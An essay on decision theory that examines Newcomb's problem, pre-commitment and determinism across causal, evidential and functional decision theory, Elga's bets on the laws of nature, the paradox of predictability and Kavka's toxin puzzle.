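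The automaton description fits a player bound by ropes or rewritten code, but not one who has signed the $2,000 contract. That player still weighs the forfeit against the extra $1,000 and decides to take one box. CDT approves of that decision because the contract has changed what two-boxing would cause. Schwarz's claim is therefore best read as applying to players whose payoffs are still those in the table. For them, either an earlier act has removed the choice, or the case for two-boxing is as strong as ever.

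### Acting as if one had committed

Yudkowsky and Soares think a player should take one box, with or without an earlier commitment. They compare the player and the predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which must give the same answer to the same sum although neither affects the other. An accurate predictor has in effect already done the player's calculation. A follower of functional decision theory (FDT) therefore imagines the opaque box empty if they take both boxes and full if they take only that one. The lesion in the smoking lesion problem doesn't calculate anything, so a follower of FDT can take one box in Newcomb's problem and still smoke.

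They also argue that if it is rational to commit oneself to an act, it should be rational to behave predictably as though one had. Binding acts take foresight and often money, and a player who hadn't heard of the game beforehand has no chance to perform one. They answer the charge that the predictor rewards irrationality by saying that the predictor rewards an action, regardless of how the player arrives at it.

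The theory's main weakness, as its proponents admit, is that it requires working out what would follow if a fixed procedure gave an output that it does not give. This is like working out what would follow if 6,288 and 1,048 did not add up to 7,336, and nobody has a satisfactory general method for doing that.

Leong reached the same advice through effective pre-commitment. Leong wrote that we can't go back and pre-commit, but we can act on the basis that it would have been good to have done so, and be sure of discovering that we were pre-committed after all. Under determinism, this discovery is certain whatever we choose, since someone who takes both boxes will discover that they were pre-committed to taking both. Its certainty is therefore no reason to choose one option over the other.

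The money that tends to come with that discovery favours one-boxing, so the case for it depends on how the choice is related to the money. A contract signed before the prediction causes the predictor to put the million in the opaque box. Without the contract, a player inclined to two-box would have found that box empty. Taking one box after the prediction has no such effect and only reveals the earlier state that the predictor examined, much as a positive test reveals an infection that the patient already has.

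The smoking lesion case shows that determinism alone doesn't make a choice secure the good outcome it reveals. Someone who gives up smoking in a deterministic world also discovers that they were pre-committed to giving it up and that they probably don't have the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares still say that giving up would be a mistake. Leong's last step therefore needs something that the lesion case lacks, such as the link between a procedure and a model of it. If FDT is right about that link, one-boxing secures the million without causing it; otherwise, one-boxing is only evidence that the million is already in the box.

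Neal points out that the philosophy student in the story can work out before choosing that her box is empty, because she knows what question the predictor asked and how philosophy students behave. Taking one box would then give her no new evidence about what her box contains, so even a follower of EDT should take both boxes.

The test from the first section compares two players who do the same thing. Suppose both take one box, one with a contract and one without, and a perfect predictor foresaw both choices. Each gets $1,000,000. Every theory agrees that the player with the contract would have lost $1,000 overall by taking both boxes, since the forfeit exceeds the gain. CDT implies that the other player gave up $1,000 for nothing. Under FDT, that player had a good reason to give it up, because a player who takes both boxes would have faced an empty box. The predictor was equally well informed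 about both players, so the remaining difference is whether the second had a good reason to leave the $1,000 behind.

### When both boxes are transparent

Many people don't one-box for EDT's reasons. Schwarz noticed this when teaching the problem to undergraduates. Many of the one-boxers agreed, after some discussion, that their reasoning would also have them take one box if both boxes were transparent. They argued that committing to one-boxing would make the predictor likely to put in the million.

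In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the transparent game, which they take from Gary Drescher, the predictor fills the second box only if it predicts that the player would leave the $1,000 after seeing both boxes full. Suppose the player sees a million dollars in the second box. CDT recommends taking both boxes, as before. EDT does too, because the player already knows the million is there and is choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. FDT still recommends leaving the $1,000.

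The case for leaving the $1,000 rests on what each policy earns over many games. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, people who would leave the $1,000 see a full box in 99 games out of 100. If they take the $1,000 whenever the other box is empty, they average $990,010. People who would take everything see a full box once in 100 games and average $11,000. A follower of EDT can also reason this way, but only before looking. Yudkowsky and Soares note that such a person would pay for a blindfold, and *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* likewise finds that EDT agents avoid looking into the box, while CDT agents are indifferent. Meacham adds that a follower of EDT who can bind themselves will do so before seeing the contents.

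The theories therefore disagree about how long a binding act stays useful.

| | Opaque box | Transparent box |
|---|---|---|
| **CDT** | Until the predictor has its information | Until the predictor has its information |
| **EDT** | Never needed | Until the player sees the contents |
| **FDT** | Never needed | Never needed |

Having been effectively pre-committed all along doesn't help a follower of EDT who sees that the transparent box is full, because they know the prediction and still want the extra $1,000. A blindfold or a contract would have helped. Only FDT makes the binding act unnecessary in every case.

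### Spohn's earlier decision

In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) tries to justify taking only the opaque box, and so getting the million, without abandoning CDT. He had been a convinced two-boxer since 1976, but had come to think that complaining that irrationality is rewarded was a sign of poor rationality.

The usual causal picture of Newcomb's problem has two arrows. One runs from the act to the money and one from the prediction to the money, with nothing running between act and prediction. Spohn adds the decision as a separate item, by which he means the whole state of belief and desire that issues in an intention. The decision causes the act. In what he calls a reflexive model, one that includes the agent's own decision among the causes, it may cause the prediction as well:

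prediction ← decision → act.

If this picture is right, deciding to take one box helps to fill it, so CDT recommends one-boxing, and all the causation runs forwards in time. The philosopher Ellery Eells had earlier proposed instead that some unknown factor causes both the prediction and the decision. In that case the decision has no influence on the prediction, and CDT recommends taking both boxes. Similarly, there is no point in resisting a desire to smoke if a gene causes both the desire and cancer, but a rational person has reason not to have the desire if the desire itself causes cancer.

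Spohn's account requires the decision to come before the prediction, although the player may first hear of the game while standing in front of the boxes. He suggests that the player was committed to one-boxing all along and discovers this by deliberating. He points out that people have settled beliefs they have never thought about, such as that there are no polar bears in Africa. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account, but thinks his treatment of a related puzzle about drinking a toxin doesn't have the same weakness.

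Neal objects that people can reconsider an earlier view and reach a different conclusion. Spohn would have to reply that such people had never really decided, because he counts a person as decided only if they also intend not to reopen the matter. That makes the model consistent, but it assumes that people can settle a later choice in advance, which was the point in dispute. A critic can say that an earlier resolution is only advice from a past self, and that someone facing the boxes still has to choose whether to take it.

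Being committed all along, in Spohn's sense, requires more than effective pre-commitment. A lifelong two-boxer might read an article in the room with the boxes and change her mind. Under determinism, she was effectively pre-committed to one-boxing when the predictor examined her, and a perfect predictor would have foreseen that the article would change her mind. But she had not decided anything at that point, so a predictor who looked only for settled dispositions would have left the opaque box empty.

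### The agent that rewrites itself

The importance of timing is easiest to see in software, because a program may be able to replace its own decision procedure. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) asked what a CDT agent would turn itself into if it could. CDT recommends that the agent replace CDT with a procedure that always takes the action it would have been best to commit to at the time of the rewrite. The new agent does well in every Newcomb-like problem that begins after the rewrite but still does badly in those that began earlier.

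They illustrate this with two copies of one program playing a prisoner's dilemma. Each copy gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Before it is copied, the program calculates that rewriting itself to cooperate will produce two cooperators, so it makes the change and each copy earns 2. If it misses that chance, each copy can still rewrite itself afterwards, but by then it treats the other's behaviour as something it can't affect, so it leaves its code alone and defects. Both earn 1, although they are identical and were always going to make the same choice.

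Suppose such an agent rewrites itself on Tuesday and plays two Newcomb games on Friday. One predictor copied the agent's code on Monday and the other on Wednesday, and each is right 99 per cent of the time. The agent takes both boxes in the Monday predictor's game and only the opaque box in the Wednesday predictor's game. It can expect about $11,000 from the first game and $990,000 from the second. Making the Monday predictor perfect would not help the agent, because that predictor would have foreseen the rewrite and that the new code would treat the boxes in its game as beyond influence.

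Effective pre-commitment is the same in both games because, under determinism, the agent was always going to do exactly what it does on Friday. The rewrite changed the agent's Friday act in one game but could not change it in the other. This is the clearest difference in behaviour between the two kinds of commitment, and improving the predictor doesn't remove it.

The gap depends on the agent having started with CDT. A follower of FDT takes one box from each pair and can expect $990,000 from each, with no rewriting. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the correct decision theory to endorse its own use. They don't consider CDT a strong candidate because it tells agents to stop using it for future problems as soon as they can. A defender of CDT can answer that the rewrite is one more act with good effects, and that it unsurprisingly can't affect a prediction already made. Neither side disputes that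 a follower of CDT can expect $979,000 more from rewriting before the prediction than after it.

Neal thinks that the usual reading of CDT is wrong about near-perfect predictors. In his view, only a predictor that simulates the player's thoughts could be that accurate, and the simulated player would be conscious and unable to tell that it was a simulation. A player making the decision may therefore be the simulated one, whose decision causes the contents of the box, so CDT recommends one-boxing. The argument applies only to predictors that use simulation, and Neal still advises taking both boxes against those that use categories.

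### Committing to everything in advance

If binding works only before the prediction, a natural response is to bind oneself now, before hearing of any particular game. Schwarz calls this pre-emptive binding and attributes the proposal to Spohn. Schmied uses the idea to reinterpret FDT. A person makes one "great commitment" to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have committed to doing. Schmied says that this person then follows FDT for all practical purposes, without needing to believe that anyone can affect the past. On this view, decision theory is about which choices are rational, and a separate "commitment theory" is about how to make one's future self depart from them.

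On this reading, FDT is advice about a binding act, which happens at a particular time. Someone who makes the great commitment at forty has the same problem as the rewriting agent with any predictor who studied them at thirty, because the commitment came too late to affect what that predictor learned. Schmied answers that hardly anyone has been modelled closely enough for this to matter. That is reasonable for people, but less so for a program whose old versions are still stored somewhere.

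*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) makes a similar point from statistics. Sjölander objects that decision theorists claim one theory outperforms another without saying how they measure performance, and proposes measuring how well people would do if somebody enforced a theory on the whole population, for instance through education. In Sjölander's model of Newcomb's problem, the theory a player follows influences the prediction, so if schools taught everyone to one-box, most players would find a full box. But the schooling comes before the prediction, so a two-boxer like Burgess could agree with all of this and still take both boxes when playing.

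The philosopher Will MacAskill's Bomb case shows what keeping such a commitment can involve. Schmied's version has two transparent boxes. Taking the right-hand box sets off a glitter bomb that takes hours to clean up. The left-hand box contains a real bomb, and anyone who takes that box will burn to death. A predictor, now long dead, put the real bomb there after forecasting that the player would see it and take the right-hand box. Otherwise, the predictor would have left the left-hand box empty. This predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. FDT recommends the left-hand box. As a policy chosen in advance, taking the left-hand box avoids the cleanup at a tiny risk of death. Taking the right-hand box is a better policy only if burning to death is more than a trillion trillion times as bad as the cleanup.

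MacAskill thinks this refutes FDT. The case also shows the difference between being bound and acting as if bound. If a machine forces a player's hand into the left-hand box, the player has lost an extraordinarily good gamble, but nobody would now call them irrational for taking that box. An unbound player could take the other box and live. Schmied describes an unbound player who still takes the left-hand box as staying loyal to a past self, and regards it as an open empirical question whether anyone could do this when their life was at stake. If most people couldn't, then the great commitment binds them less securely than physical restraint would, and a good predictor would know this.

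Schwarz has a different objection, which applies even to people who would keep the commitment. In a game he calls Newcomb's Revenge, the boxes look the same, but a demon has tried to find out what the player would do in the original Newcomb's problem. The demon leaves the opaque box empty for one-boxers and puts $1,000,000 in it for two-boxers. Everyone, including a follower of FDT, should take both boxes in the Revenge game. People who would one-box in Newcomb's problem get $1,000, and people who would two-box get $1,001,000.

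Yudkowsky and Soares regard a problem as unfair if it rewards or punishes agents for their decision procedure rather than for what they do. Newcomb's predictor responds to a forecast of the choice the player is about to make, whereas Schwarz's demon responds to a choice the player would make in some other game. This difference doesn't determine which disposition a person should acquire, because a demon can pay for either. With perfect predictors, a disposition to one-box earns more than a disposition to two-box only if Newcomb's problem makes up more than about 50.03 per cent of the games of these two kinds that a person will play.

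A commenter on Schwarz's post replied that the two games are far from equally common. People constantly judge one another's character to decide how far to trust each other, and they give more trust to those who would not abuse it. Hardly anyone rewards people for being the sort who would. Another comment in the thread was that much of this may come from what people value. Someone who cares about integrity, or about the other person, has reasons to be trustworthy that don't require a new decision theory.

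The reply about frequency is convincing for ordinary life, but it makes pre-emptive binding a bet on which predictors one will meet. The player who signed a contract the day before the examination had already heard which game was coming, and so had much less to guess about.

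## A bet on deterministic laws of nature

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor links the player's past to the money. Arif Ahmed devised bets that leave out the predictor and make the prize depend directly on the laws of nature and the distant past. *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (Elga 2021) turns these bets into a matching pair to show that CDT has more serious problems than its defenders had thought.

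### Two bets on one theory

Suppose a woman is 90 per cent confident that a deterministic theory of physics, D, is true, where D might be a version of Newtonian mechanics. In the first bet, she endorses D by raising her hand and denies it by keeping her hand down. She wins a prize if what she asserts is true, and she cares only about the prize. It seems obvious that she should raise her hand.

The second bet involves the same two acts but different prizes. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, implies that she raises her hand now. She gets $1,000,000 if H is true, whatever she does, and $1,000 for keeping her hand down.

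| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| **She raises her hand** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **She keeps it down** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with a fact about 1900 in place of the full box. She has no influence over 1900, so anyone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem should keep their hand down here.

To get both answers from CDT, we have to work out what would happen if she took each option. Gallow argues in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that all the founders of CDT relied on such judgements, although they interpreted them differently. Determinism makes these judgements awkward because, as McNamara explains in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, the standard theory implies that if anything in the present were different, either something would violate the laws or the distant past would be different.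 *Decision-making under determinism* traces the difficulty to logic. She controls neither the past nor the laws, but together they logically imply whether her hand goes up, which she does control, so she can't hold both fixed and still compare two options.

Suppose she thinks that, if D is true, she is equally likely to raise her hand or keep it down. Then there is a 45 per cent chance that D is true and she raises it, a 45 per cent chance that D is true and she keeps it down, and a 10 per cent chance that D is false whatever she does.

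Suppose she holds the past fixed. If D is true and she is going to keep her hand down, raising it would have required different laws, so D would have been false and her endorsement would have lost. Endorsing D therefore wins only in the 45 per cent of cases where D is true and she was going to raise her hand anyway. Denying D wins in those same cases, because keeping her hand down would have required different laws, and also in the 10 per cent where D is false, which makes 55 per cent in total. More evidence for D would narrow the gap but not reverse it. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, therefore complain that CDT as it stands tells people to deny Newtonian physics however confident of it they are.

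If she holds the laws fixed instead, endorsing D wins 90 per cent of the time, as it should. But CDT now gets the second bet wrong. If D is true and she had raised her hand, the world in 1900 would have been in a state that led to her raising it, and she would have had the million. By CDT's calculation, raising her hand is therefore $899,000 better.

| What she holds fixed | Bet on the laws | Bet on the past |
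|---|---|---|
| **The past** | Deny D | Keep the hand down |
| **The laws** | Endorse D | Raise the hand |
| **Answers expected of CDT** | Endorse D | Keep the hand down |

### Elga's proof

Elga proves that no way of imagining the options, however subtle, can give both expected answers if the theory values an option by averaging over what might happen, using the probabilities that apply on the supposition that the agent takes it. EDT and the main versions of CDT all value options this way and differ only in the kind of supposition they use. We can write these probabilities as follows.

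| Supposition | H and D | H, not D | D, not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **She raises her hand** | a | b | 0 | c |
| **She keeps it down** | 0 | d | e | f |

The zeros mark impossible combinations, since H and D together imply that she raises her hand, and D without H implies that she doesn't.

In the bet on the laws, endorsing D must be more likely to win than denying it, so a > d + f. In the bet on the past, let M be the large prize and T the small one. Keeping the hand down must be worth more than raising it, so M(a + b) < Md + T. This has to hold however small T is compared with M, which requires a + b ≤ d. So a has to be greater than d for the bet on the laws and no greater than d for the bet on the past.

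The proof is not a problem for a follower of EDT, because they never wanted to keep the hand down in the second bet. A follower of CDT must give up one of the two answers or find a flaw in how the proof combines them.

### Fusco's reply

Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, questions the assumption that the woman uses the same probabilities in both bets. She may start with the same probabilities, but deliberating can change them. As she becomes surer that she will raise her hand, she also becomes surer that the past was one that would make her raise it. The prizes influence which option she leans towards, so she may act on quite different probabilities in the two bets.

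In Fusco's main example, someone in Hoboken, New Jersey, can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. An excellent predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she predicted that the person would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she predicted the trip. A person who is 75 per cent sure of staying values staying at $7.50 and going at $3.75. But once they think the trip is more than 40 per cent likely, going looks better, and it looks better still as the bus approaches Secaucus. Whichever they do, they end up confident that they chose well.

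In another version, the predictor has put $20 in the person's bank account if she foresaw that they would stay home, and the person can collect $5 by going to Secaucus. This is a small Newcomb's problem, and a follower of CDT takes the bus. The same person, starting from the same expectations, can therefore stay home in one problem and travel in the other without inconsistency. Fusco argues that the woman can likewise endorse D in one bet and keep her hand down in the other.

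If someone offers her both bets at once, so that raising her hand or keeping it down settles both, the prizes add up and she faces a new decision problem. When the prize for being right about D is more than $1,000, keeping her hand down no longer pays more in every case, so CDT's argument for two-boxing doesn't apply.

This reply blocks the step from Elga's inequalities to a contradiction, but it is less clear that it secures the two answers. Once the woman has become certain that she will endorse D, she can be content with that only if she thinks that denying D would have lost, which means that D would still have been true and the past different. In the other bet, once she has become certain that she will keep her hand down, she can be content with that only if she thinks that raising it would not have brought her the million, which means that the past would have been the same and D false.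 Fusco declines to say whether the past or the laws would have been different, on the grounds that the practical question doesn't seem to depend on it. But if the answer is the same in both bets, one of the unwanted results returns.

### Kment's reply

In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment thinks that a person should hold fixed everything their decision doesn't causally affect, including the past and the laws. These facts may rule out an option, so the person should assess each option on the assumption that it is compatible with them.

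Another of Ahmed's bets shows the appeal of this rule. Someone certain of determinism can raise an arm or keep it down. Let P be the proposition that yesterday's state of the world and the actual laws together entail that the arm stays down.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Arm raised** | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| **Arm down** | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

Raising the arm is $9 better in each column, so CDT with the past held fixed recommends it. But under determinism P is true exactly when the arm stays down, so everyone who raises an arm loses $1 and everyone else wins $1. On Kment's rule, a person who considers raising the arm assumes that the past and the laws allow it. P is then false, so they can expect to lose $1.

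Under the rule, a person follows EDT if they are certain that facts beyond their influence settle what they will do, and CDT if they are certain that these facts don't. Anyone who is unsure uses a weighted average of the two. Suppose a Newcomb player trusts the predictor to be right 99 per cent of the time and thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty. If the player is certain of determinism, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. If the player instead thinks the past gives one of the acts only a 99.99 per cent chance, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000.

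Kment defends this jump. Under determinism, assuming that one-boxing is possible amounts to assuming that the player will one-box, which is strong evidence that the box is full. If each act has some chance of happening, both are possible anyway, so the assumption is no evidence about the box. This explains the jump, but the two views of physics still have very different practical consequences, and the player might never be able to tell which view is true.

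The rule can also recommend betting against a theory that is probably true. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that D is true and the past makes the woman deny it, a 10 per cent chance that D is true and the past makes her endorse it, and a 30 per cent chance that D is false and both options are open. When she considers endorsing D, she sets aside the 60 per cent, which leaves a 25 per cent chance that D is true. When she considers denying D, she sets aside the 10 per cent, which leaves a chance of about 33 per cent that D is false. Denying D is therefore the better bet, although D is 70 per cent likely to be true. Kment finds this plausible on reflection.

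Sandgren and Williamson suggest a smaller repair to CDT in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (2020). As Kment describes it, a person should ignore an outcome if they are certain that their act could lead to it only by breaking the laws of nature. This gives the right answer about the raised arm, but in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, Solomon doubts that it preserves two-boxing in every Newcomb problem.

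Only Kment's theory gives effective pre-commitment a practical role. Under it, a player who is certain of being effectively pre-committed, but doesn't know to which act, should take one box even without a contract or rewritten code. Under ordinary CDT, the same certainty doesn't affect what the player should do.

### "If I had done otherwise"

People find Leong's assurance about discovering that we were pre-committed encouraging because they apply it to every act they are still considering, as well as to the one they will perform. Applied that way, it is a claim about what would have been the case if they had acted differently, and its truth depends on what we allow to vary.

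Suppose a player in a deterministic world takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. If we hold the laws of nature fixed, her whole earlier history would have been slightly different had she taken only the opaque box, and she would have been effectively pre-committed to one-boxing. A perfect predictor would have foreseen this and put the million in the box. On this reading, each option implies a different past, and "you were always committed to whatever you choose" is true whichever option she takes.

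If we hold the past fixed, the box would still have been empty had she taken only that box. Everything would have gone as it did until about the time of the choice, when something contrary to the actual laws would have led her to act differently. Her pre-commitment to two-boxing would have failed, rather than having been a pre-commitment to one-boxing all along. CDT normally compares options in this way, so Leong's assurance gives its followers no reason to leave the $1,000 behind.

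Neither reading gives her the power to cause a change in the past or to break a law. *Can you control the past?* nevertheless argues that people can "control" events they don't cause. Its main example is a pair of identical deterministic programs with identical inputs. Whatever one writes on a whiteboard, the other writes too, even if they are light years apart.

Allowing the past to vary also doesn't guarantee the player the million. As Kment notes, the differences in the past might be very small. Perhaps a few particles would have been elsewhere in 1900. A predictor who relied on a personality test might have seen the same answers and still left the box empty. On this reading, the player gets the million only if the past varies in a way the predictor would have noticed.

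*Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* sets out and argues against one attempt to avoid the dilemma, which is to claim that a different choice would have changed neither the laws nor the initial conditions of the universe.

### Whether a determined agent decides anything

Several commenters on Leong's post thought this whole discussion rested on a mistake. One objected that we can't talk about agents making decisions if determinism has already settled what they do. Another pointed out that a choice in game theory is a fork where the agent may go either way, so treating the same choice as fixed is a contradiction.

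A LessWrong contributor made a similar objection about prediction in November 2025, arguing that asking what a well-predicted player should choose is like asking what a circuit should choose when it is already wired. The contributor proposed a test in which you lose $100,000 if someone can forecast, a day ahead, which side of the bed you will get out of, and is right more than 75 per cent of the time for a month. If you lose, the contributor concludes that you were not choosing freely, because you had every reason to frustrate the forecasts and couldn't.

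Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, show mathematically which part of this complaint is right. If the predictor's accuracy is fixed whatever the player does, the player can't also be free to choose any odds of one-boxing independently of the forecast. For example, a player who two-boxes three times in four regardless of the forecast makes a perfect predictor impossible. We have to decide whether to hold the accuracy or the player's independence fixed. Wolpert and Benford still find a best choice either way, which is one box if the accuracy is fixed and two if the independence is.

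James Joyce, who defends CDT, accepts something close to the objection. He holds that if D is true, one of the woman's apparent options is impossible, so she isn't really facing a decision. She should therefore choose as if D were false. Kment replies with a bet on determinism itself. Betting on it pays $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against it costs $1,000,000 if it is true and pays $1 if it is false. Someone nearly certain of determinism who followed Joyce's reasoning would consider only the case in which it is false, and so would bet against it, risking $1,000,000 to win $1.

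Leong answered the critics by arguing that deciding requires only that the agent can imagine alternatives and compare them. The alternatives don't all have to be open in the libertarian sense. A chess program decides in this way. Its code and the position fix its next move, but it still has to examine other moves and reject them, and it would play differently without the part that compares moves. The moves it rejects don't need to have been possible given that code and position.

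The same point explains why determinism doesn't make deliberation idle. According to an ancient argument, often called the lazy argument, a sick man needn't call a doctor, because if he is going to recover he will recover anyway. The mistake is in the word "anyway", since the call may help cause the recovery, just as the cables hold up the bridge in a deterministic world. The call would be pointless only if fatalism, the view that the same thing will happen whatever we do, were true. Similarly, deliberation is usually one of the causes of a choice, and without it the person would often have chosen something else.

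A person also cannot skip deliberation by looking up the answer. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, describes deliberation as pure thinking through which people can learn what they are inclined to do without observing anything new. *Decisions are not about changing the world* goes further, treating a decision as only learning which possible world is actual. That would make deciding a way of predicting oneself, which most decision theorists would not accept.

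The bed test shows less than its author thought, because the sleeper never hears the forecast. People are bad at behaving randomly, and a good forecaster can exploit that. But if the forecaster announced "left side" every evening, anyone with $100,000 at stake would get out on the right.

### Forecasts that the agent hears

A very simple machine can do the same. Imagine a lamp with a keypad on which someone types a forecast, 1 for "on" or 0 for "off", and which is wired to do the opposite. If the forecast is x, the output is 1 − x, so a correct forecast would require x = 1 − x. The only solution is one half, and the lamp can't be half on. Every forecast anyone types in will therefore be wrong, even though the lamp is deterministic and an electrician could explain every step.

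Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability, and it goes back to Michael Scriven. In the nineteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace had imagined an intelligence that knew the position and momentum of every particle and could therefore predict everything in a deterministic universe. Ismael, in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, asks what would happen if such an intelligence had to reveal its forecast to a device like the lamp. It seems that the device must falsify a forecast that can't be wrong.

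Rummens and Cuypers resolve this in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (2009) by separating two senses of "predictable". Determinism implies that an observer outside the universe could in principle predict all of its future states. It doesn't imply that a predictor inside the universe could, because that predictor is part of what it has to predict. Someone who knows which forecast will go into the keypad can easily predict what the lamp will do, unless that forecast is their own.

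In *The Paradox of Predictability*, Ismael (2016) applies the argument to people. Most of us believe we could adopt and carry out a policy of acting against any prediction we heard. Ismael argues that this kind of freedom is compatible with deterministic laws. Other philosophers think the existing solutions don't go deep enough, and take the paradox as a reason to believe that laws of nature summarise what happens rather than govern it.

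The paradox affects Newcomb's problem when the boxes are transparent, because the player can then see what the predictor forecast. Suppose the predictor fills the second box whenever it expects the player to leave the $1,000. A contrary player resolves to take the $1,000 if the second box is full and leave it if the box is empty. Either forecast will be wrong, so no perfect predictor can play this game with this player. Drescher's version avoids this because its predictor forecasts only what the player would do on seeing the second box full. The contrary player would take everything, so the predictor correctly leaves the second box empty.

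Even a predictor who keeps quiet faces practical limits. In chaotic systems, small measurement errors grow very fast. If an error grew tenfold every day, a measurement accurate to one part in a billion would be useless for forecasting nine days ahead. Computation also takes time, and a predictor who must fill the boxes today can't use a forecast of tomorrow that takes a week to compute. Wolpert and Benford also cite a proof that any given prediction algorithm must fail on at least one task.

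The past and the laws of nature may fix an act even if chaos and slow computers limit what anyone can know about it. If quantum chance affects the choice, however, they fix only the act's probability.

If determinism is true, there is therefore a fact about what an agent will do, but it doesn't follow that anyone can know that fact in time to use it. A tenant's effective pre-commitment to paying doesn't help the landlord unless the landlord can find out about it before handing over the keys. A large deposit leaves the landlord with much less to find out, since it is enough to know that the tenant would hate to lose it.

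Binding can also keep a forecast correct after the person it concerns has heard it. A contrary person who is not bound may do the opposite of what was predicted, as the lamp does. But once Ulysses was tied to the mast, his crew could have told him that he would still be there after they passed the Sirens, and he could not have proved them wrong.

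## The toxin puzzle, where binding devices are forbidden

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a prize that a person has to win without a binding device like Ulysses' ropes. An eccentric billionaire shows her a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will check for the intention, and she has no doubt that the scanner works. If it finds the intention, the money will be in her account by ten in the morning, hours before she is due to drink. She is then free to change her mind and keep the money without drinking.

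If the billionaire paid for drinking, the player would drink, since she thinks $1,000,000 is well worth a day's illness. Her son, a strategist at the Pentagon, suggests that she give herself a separate reason to drink. She could promise someone who would never release her that she will drink. She could also sign away everything she owns to her least favourite political party if she doesn't drink, or hire a hitman to kill her if she doesn't. Any of these would make drinking the sensible thing to do tomorrow, so she could easily intend it tonight. But the billionaire's contract excludes all such incentives, along with tricks such as paying a hypnotist to implant the intention or arranging to forget the main facts. Kavka adds that a promise to oneself might work for strange people who take pride in never releasing themselves from one, but the player isn't like that.

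These exclusions cover contracts, forfeits and deposits, and rewriting one's own code would presumably count as a trick. The scanner also makes visible acts unnecessary, because the billionaire can read the player's mind. That leaves only her state of mind and whatever it will lead her to do, so the puzzle nearly isolates effective pre-commitment. It does not fully isolate it, because the scanner detects an intention, whereas effective pre-commitment concerns what she will actually do. Suppose a perfect predictor offered the same prize to people who were going to drink.

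| At midnight | The next afternoon | Scanner | Predictor of drinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intends to drink | Drinks | Pays | Pays |
| Intends to drink | Has changed her mind | Pays | Doesn't pay |
| Has no such intention | Drinks, mistaking it for water | Doesn't pay | Pays |
| Has no such intention | Doesn't drink | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay |

If determinism is true, a player who intends to drink the toxin but later changes her mind was effectively pre-committed to not drinking it, yet she still gets the money. A player who drinks it only because she mistakes it for water was effectively pre-committed to drinking it, but she gets nothing. So intending to do something is different from being effectively pre-committed to it. An intention is also hard to class as formal pre-commitment, since the player has put nothing at stake and given up no option.

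The scanner doesn't have to be perfect. Wapner (2024) cites estimates that current lie detection is 70 to 80 per cent accurate at recognising both true statements and lies. At 75 per cent, a player who truthfully said she intended to drink would get the money three times in four, and a liar once in four. Intending to drink would still be worth $500,000 more on average than lying about it.

### Why she can't just intend it

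Kavka thinks that an intention is a disposition to act, based on reasons for the act, which are features or consequences of the act that the agent values. If an intention were just a silent order to oneself, the player could give the order at midnight. On his view, she needs a reason to drink. The $1,000,000 doesn't provide one, because by the afternoon it will either be in her account or not, and drinking can't change that. Drinking can only make her ill. She knows this at midnight, so she has no reason on which to base the intention.

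She can't form the intention now while planning to drop it in the morning, because someone who plans to change her mind doesn't intend to drink. At most, Kavka says, she intends to intend it. Treating the offer like Newcomb's problem, with drinking as a sign that she has won, doesn't help either, because she can check her bank balance before she drinks. As in the game with transparent boxes, even a follower of EDT would then have no reason to make the sacrifice.

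Kavka concludes that people can't intend whatever they want to intend, any more than they can believe whatever they want to believe. It would be hard to win a prize for believing that it is raining when the sky is clear. He thinks our reasons for acting limit what we can intend in the same way, though he allows that the player might form the intention with extreme difficulty.

The player has an excellent reason to intend to drink and no reason to drink. Kavka says that when reasons to intend and reasons to act diverge like this, the player's rationality must fail somewhere. She might drink irrationally, fail to form an intention that would be rational to have, or come to believe falsely that she must drink to get the money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) suggests that something like this last outcome may happen quite naturally. A player who half believes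 that taking the money without drinking would jinx her might form the intention easily, but she can't deliberately plan to be superstitious.

### Gauthier's couch

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, argues that the player can form the intention because drinking would be rational. Kavka bases reasons for intending to act on reasons for acting, but Gauthier thinks reasons for acting sometimes depend on reasons for intending. He judges a method of deliberating by how well a person's life goes when they use it, counting the opportunities it opens up as well as the acts it recommends. A player who keeps any commitment that leaves her better off than making none can win $1,000,000 in exchange for a day's illness, while a player who decides afresh each morning can't. Gauthier concludes that the first player's method is the rational one, and that drinking is therefore rational.

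To persuade doubters, Gauthier imagines that the player could spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in her mouth and a timer set to release the toxin at eight in the morning. If the donor accepted this as evidence of her intention, the money would surely be worth a bad night and a day's illness. But she could get the same money without the bad night by simply making up her mind to drink. Gauthier argues that if using the couch is rational, making up her mind must be as well.

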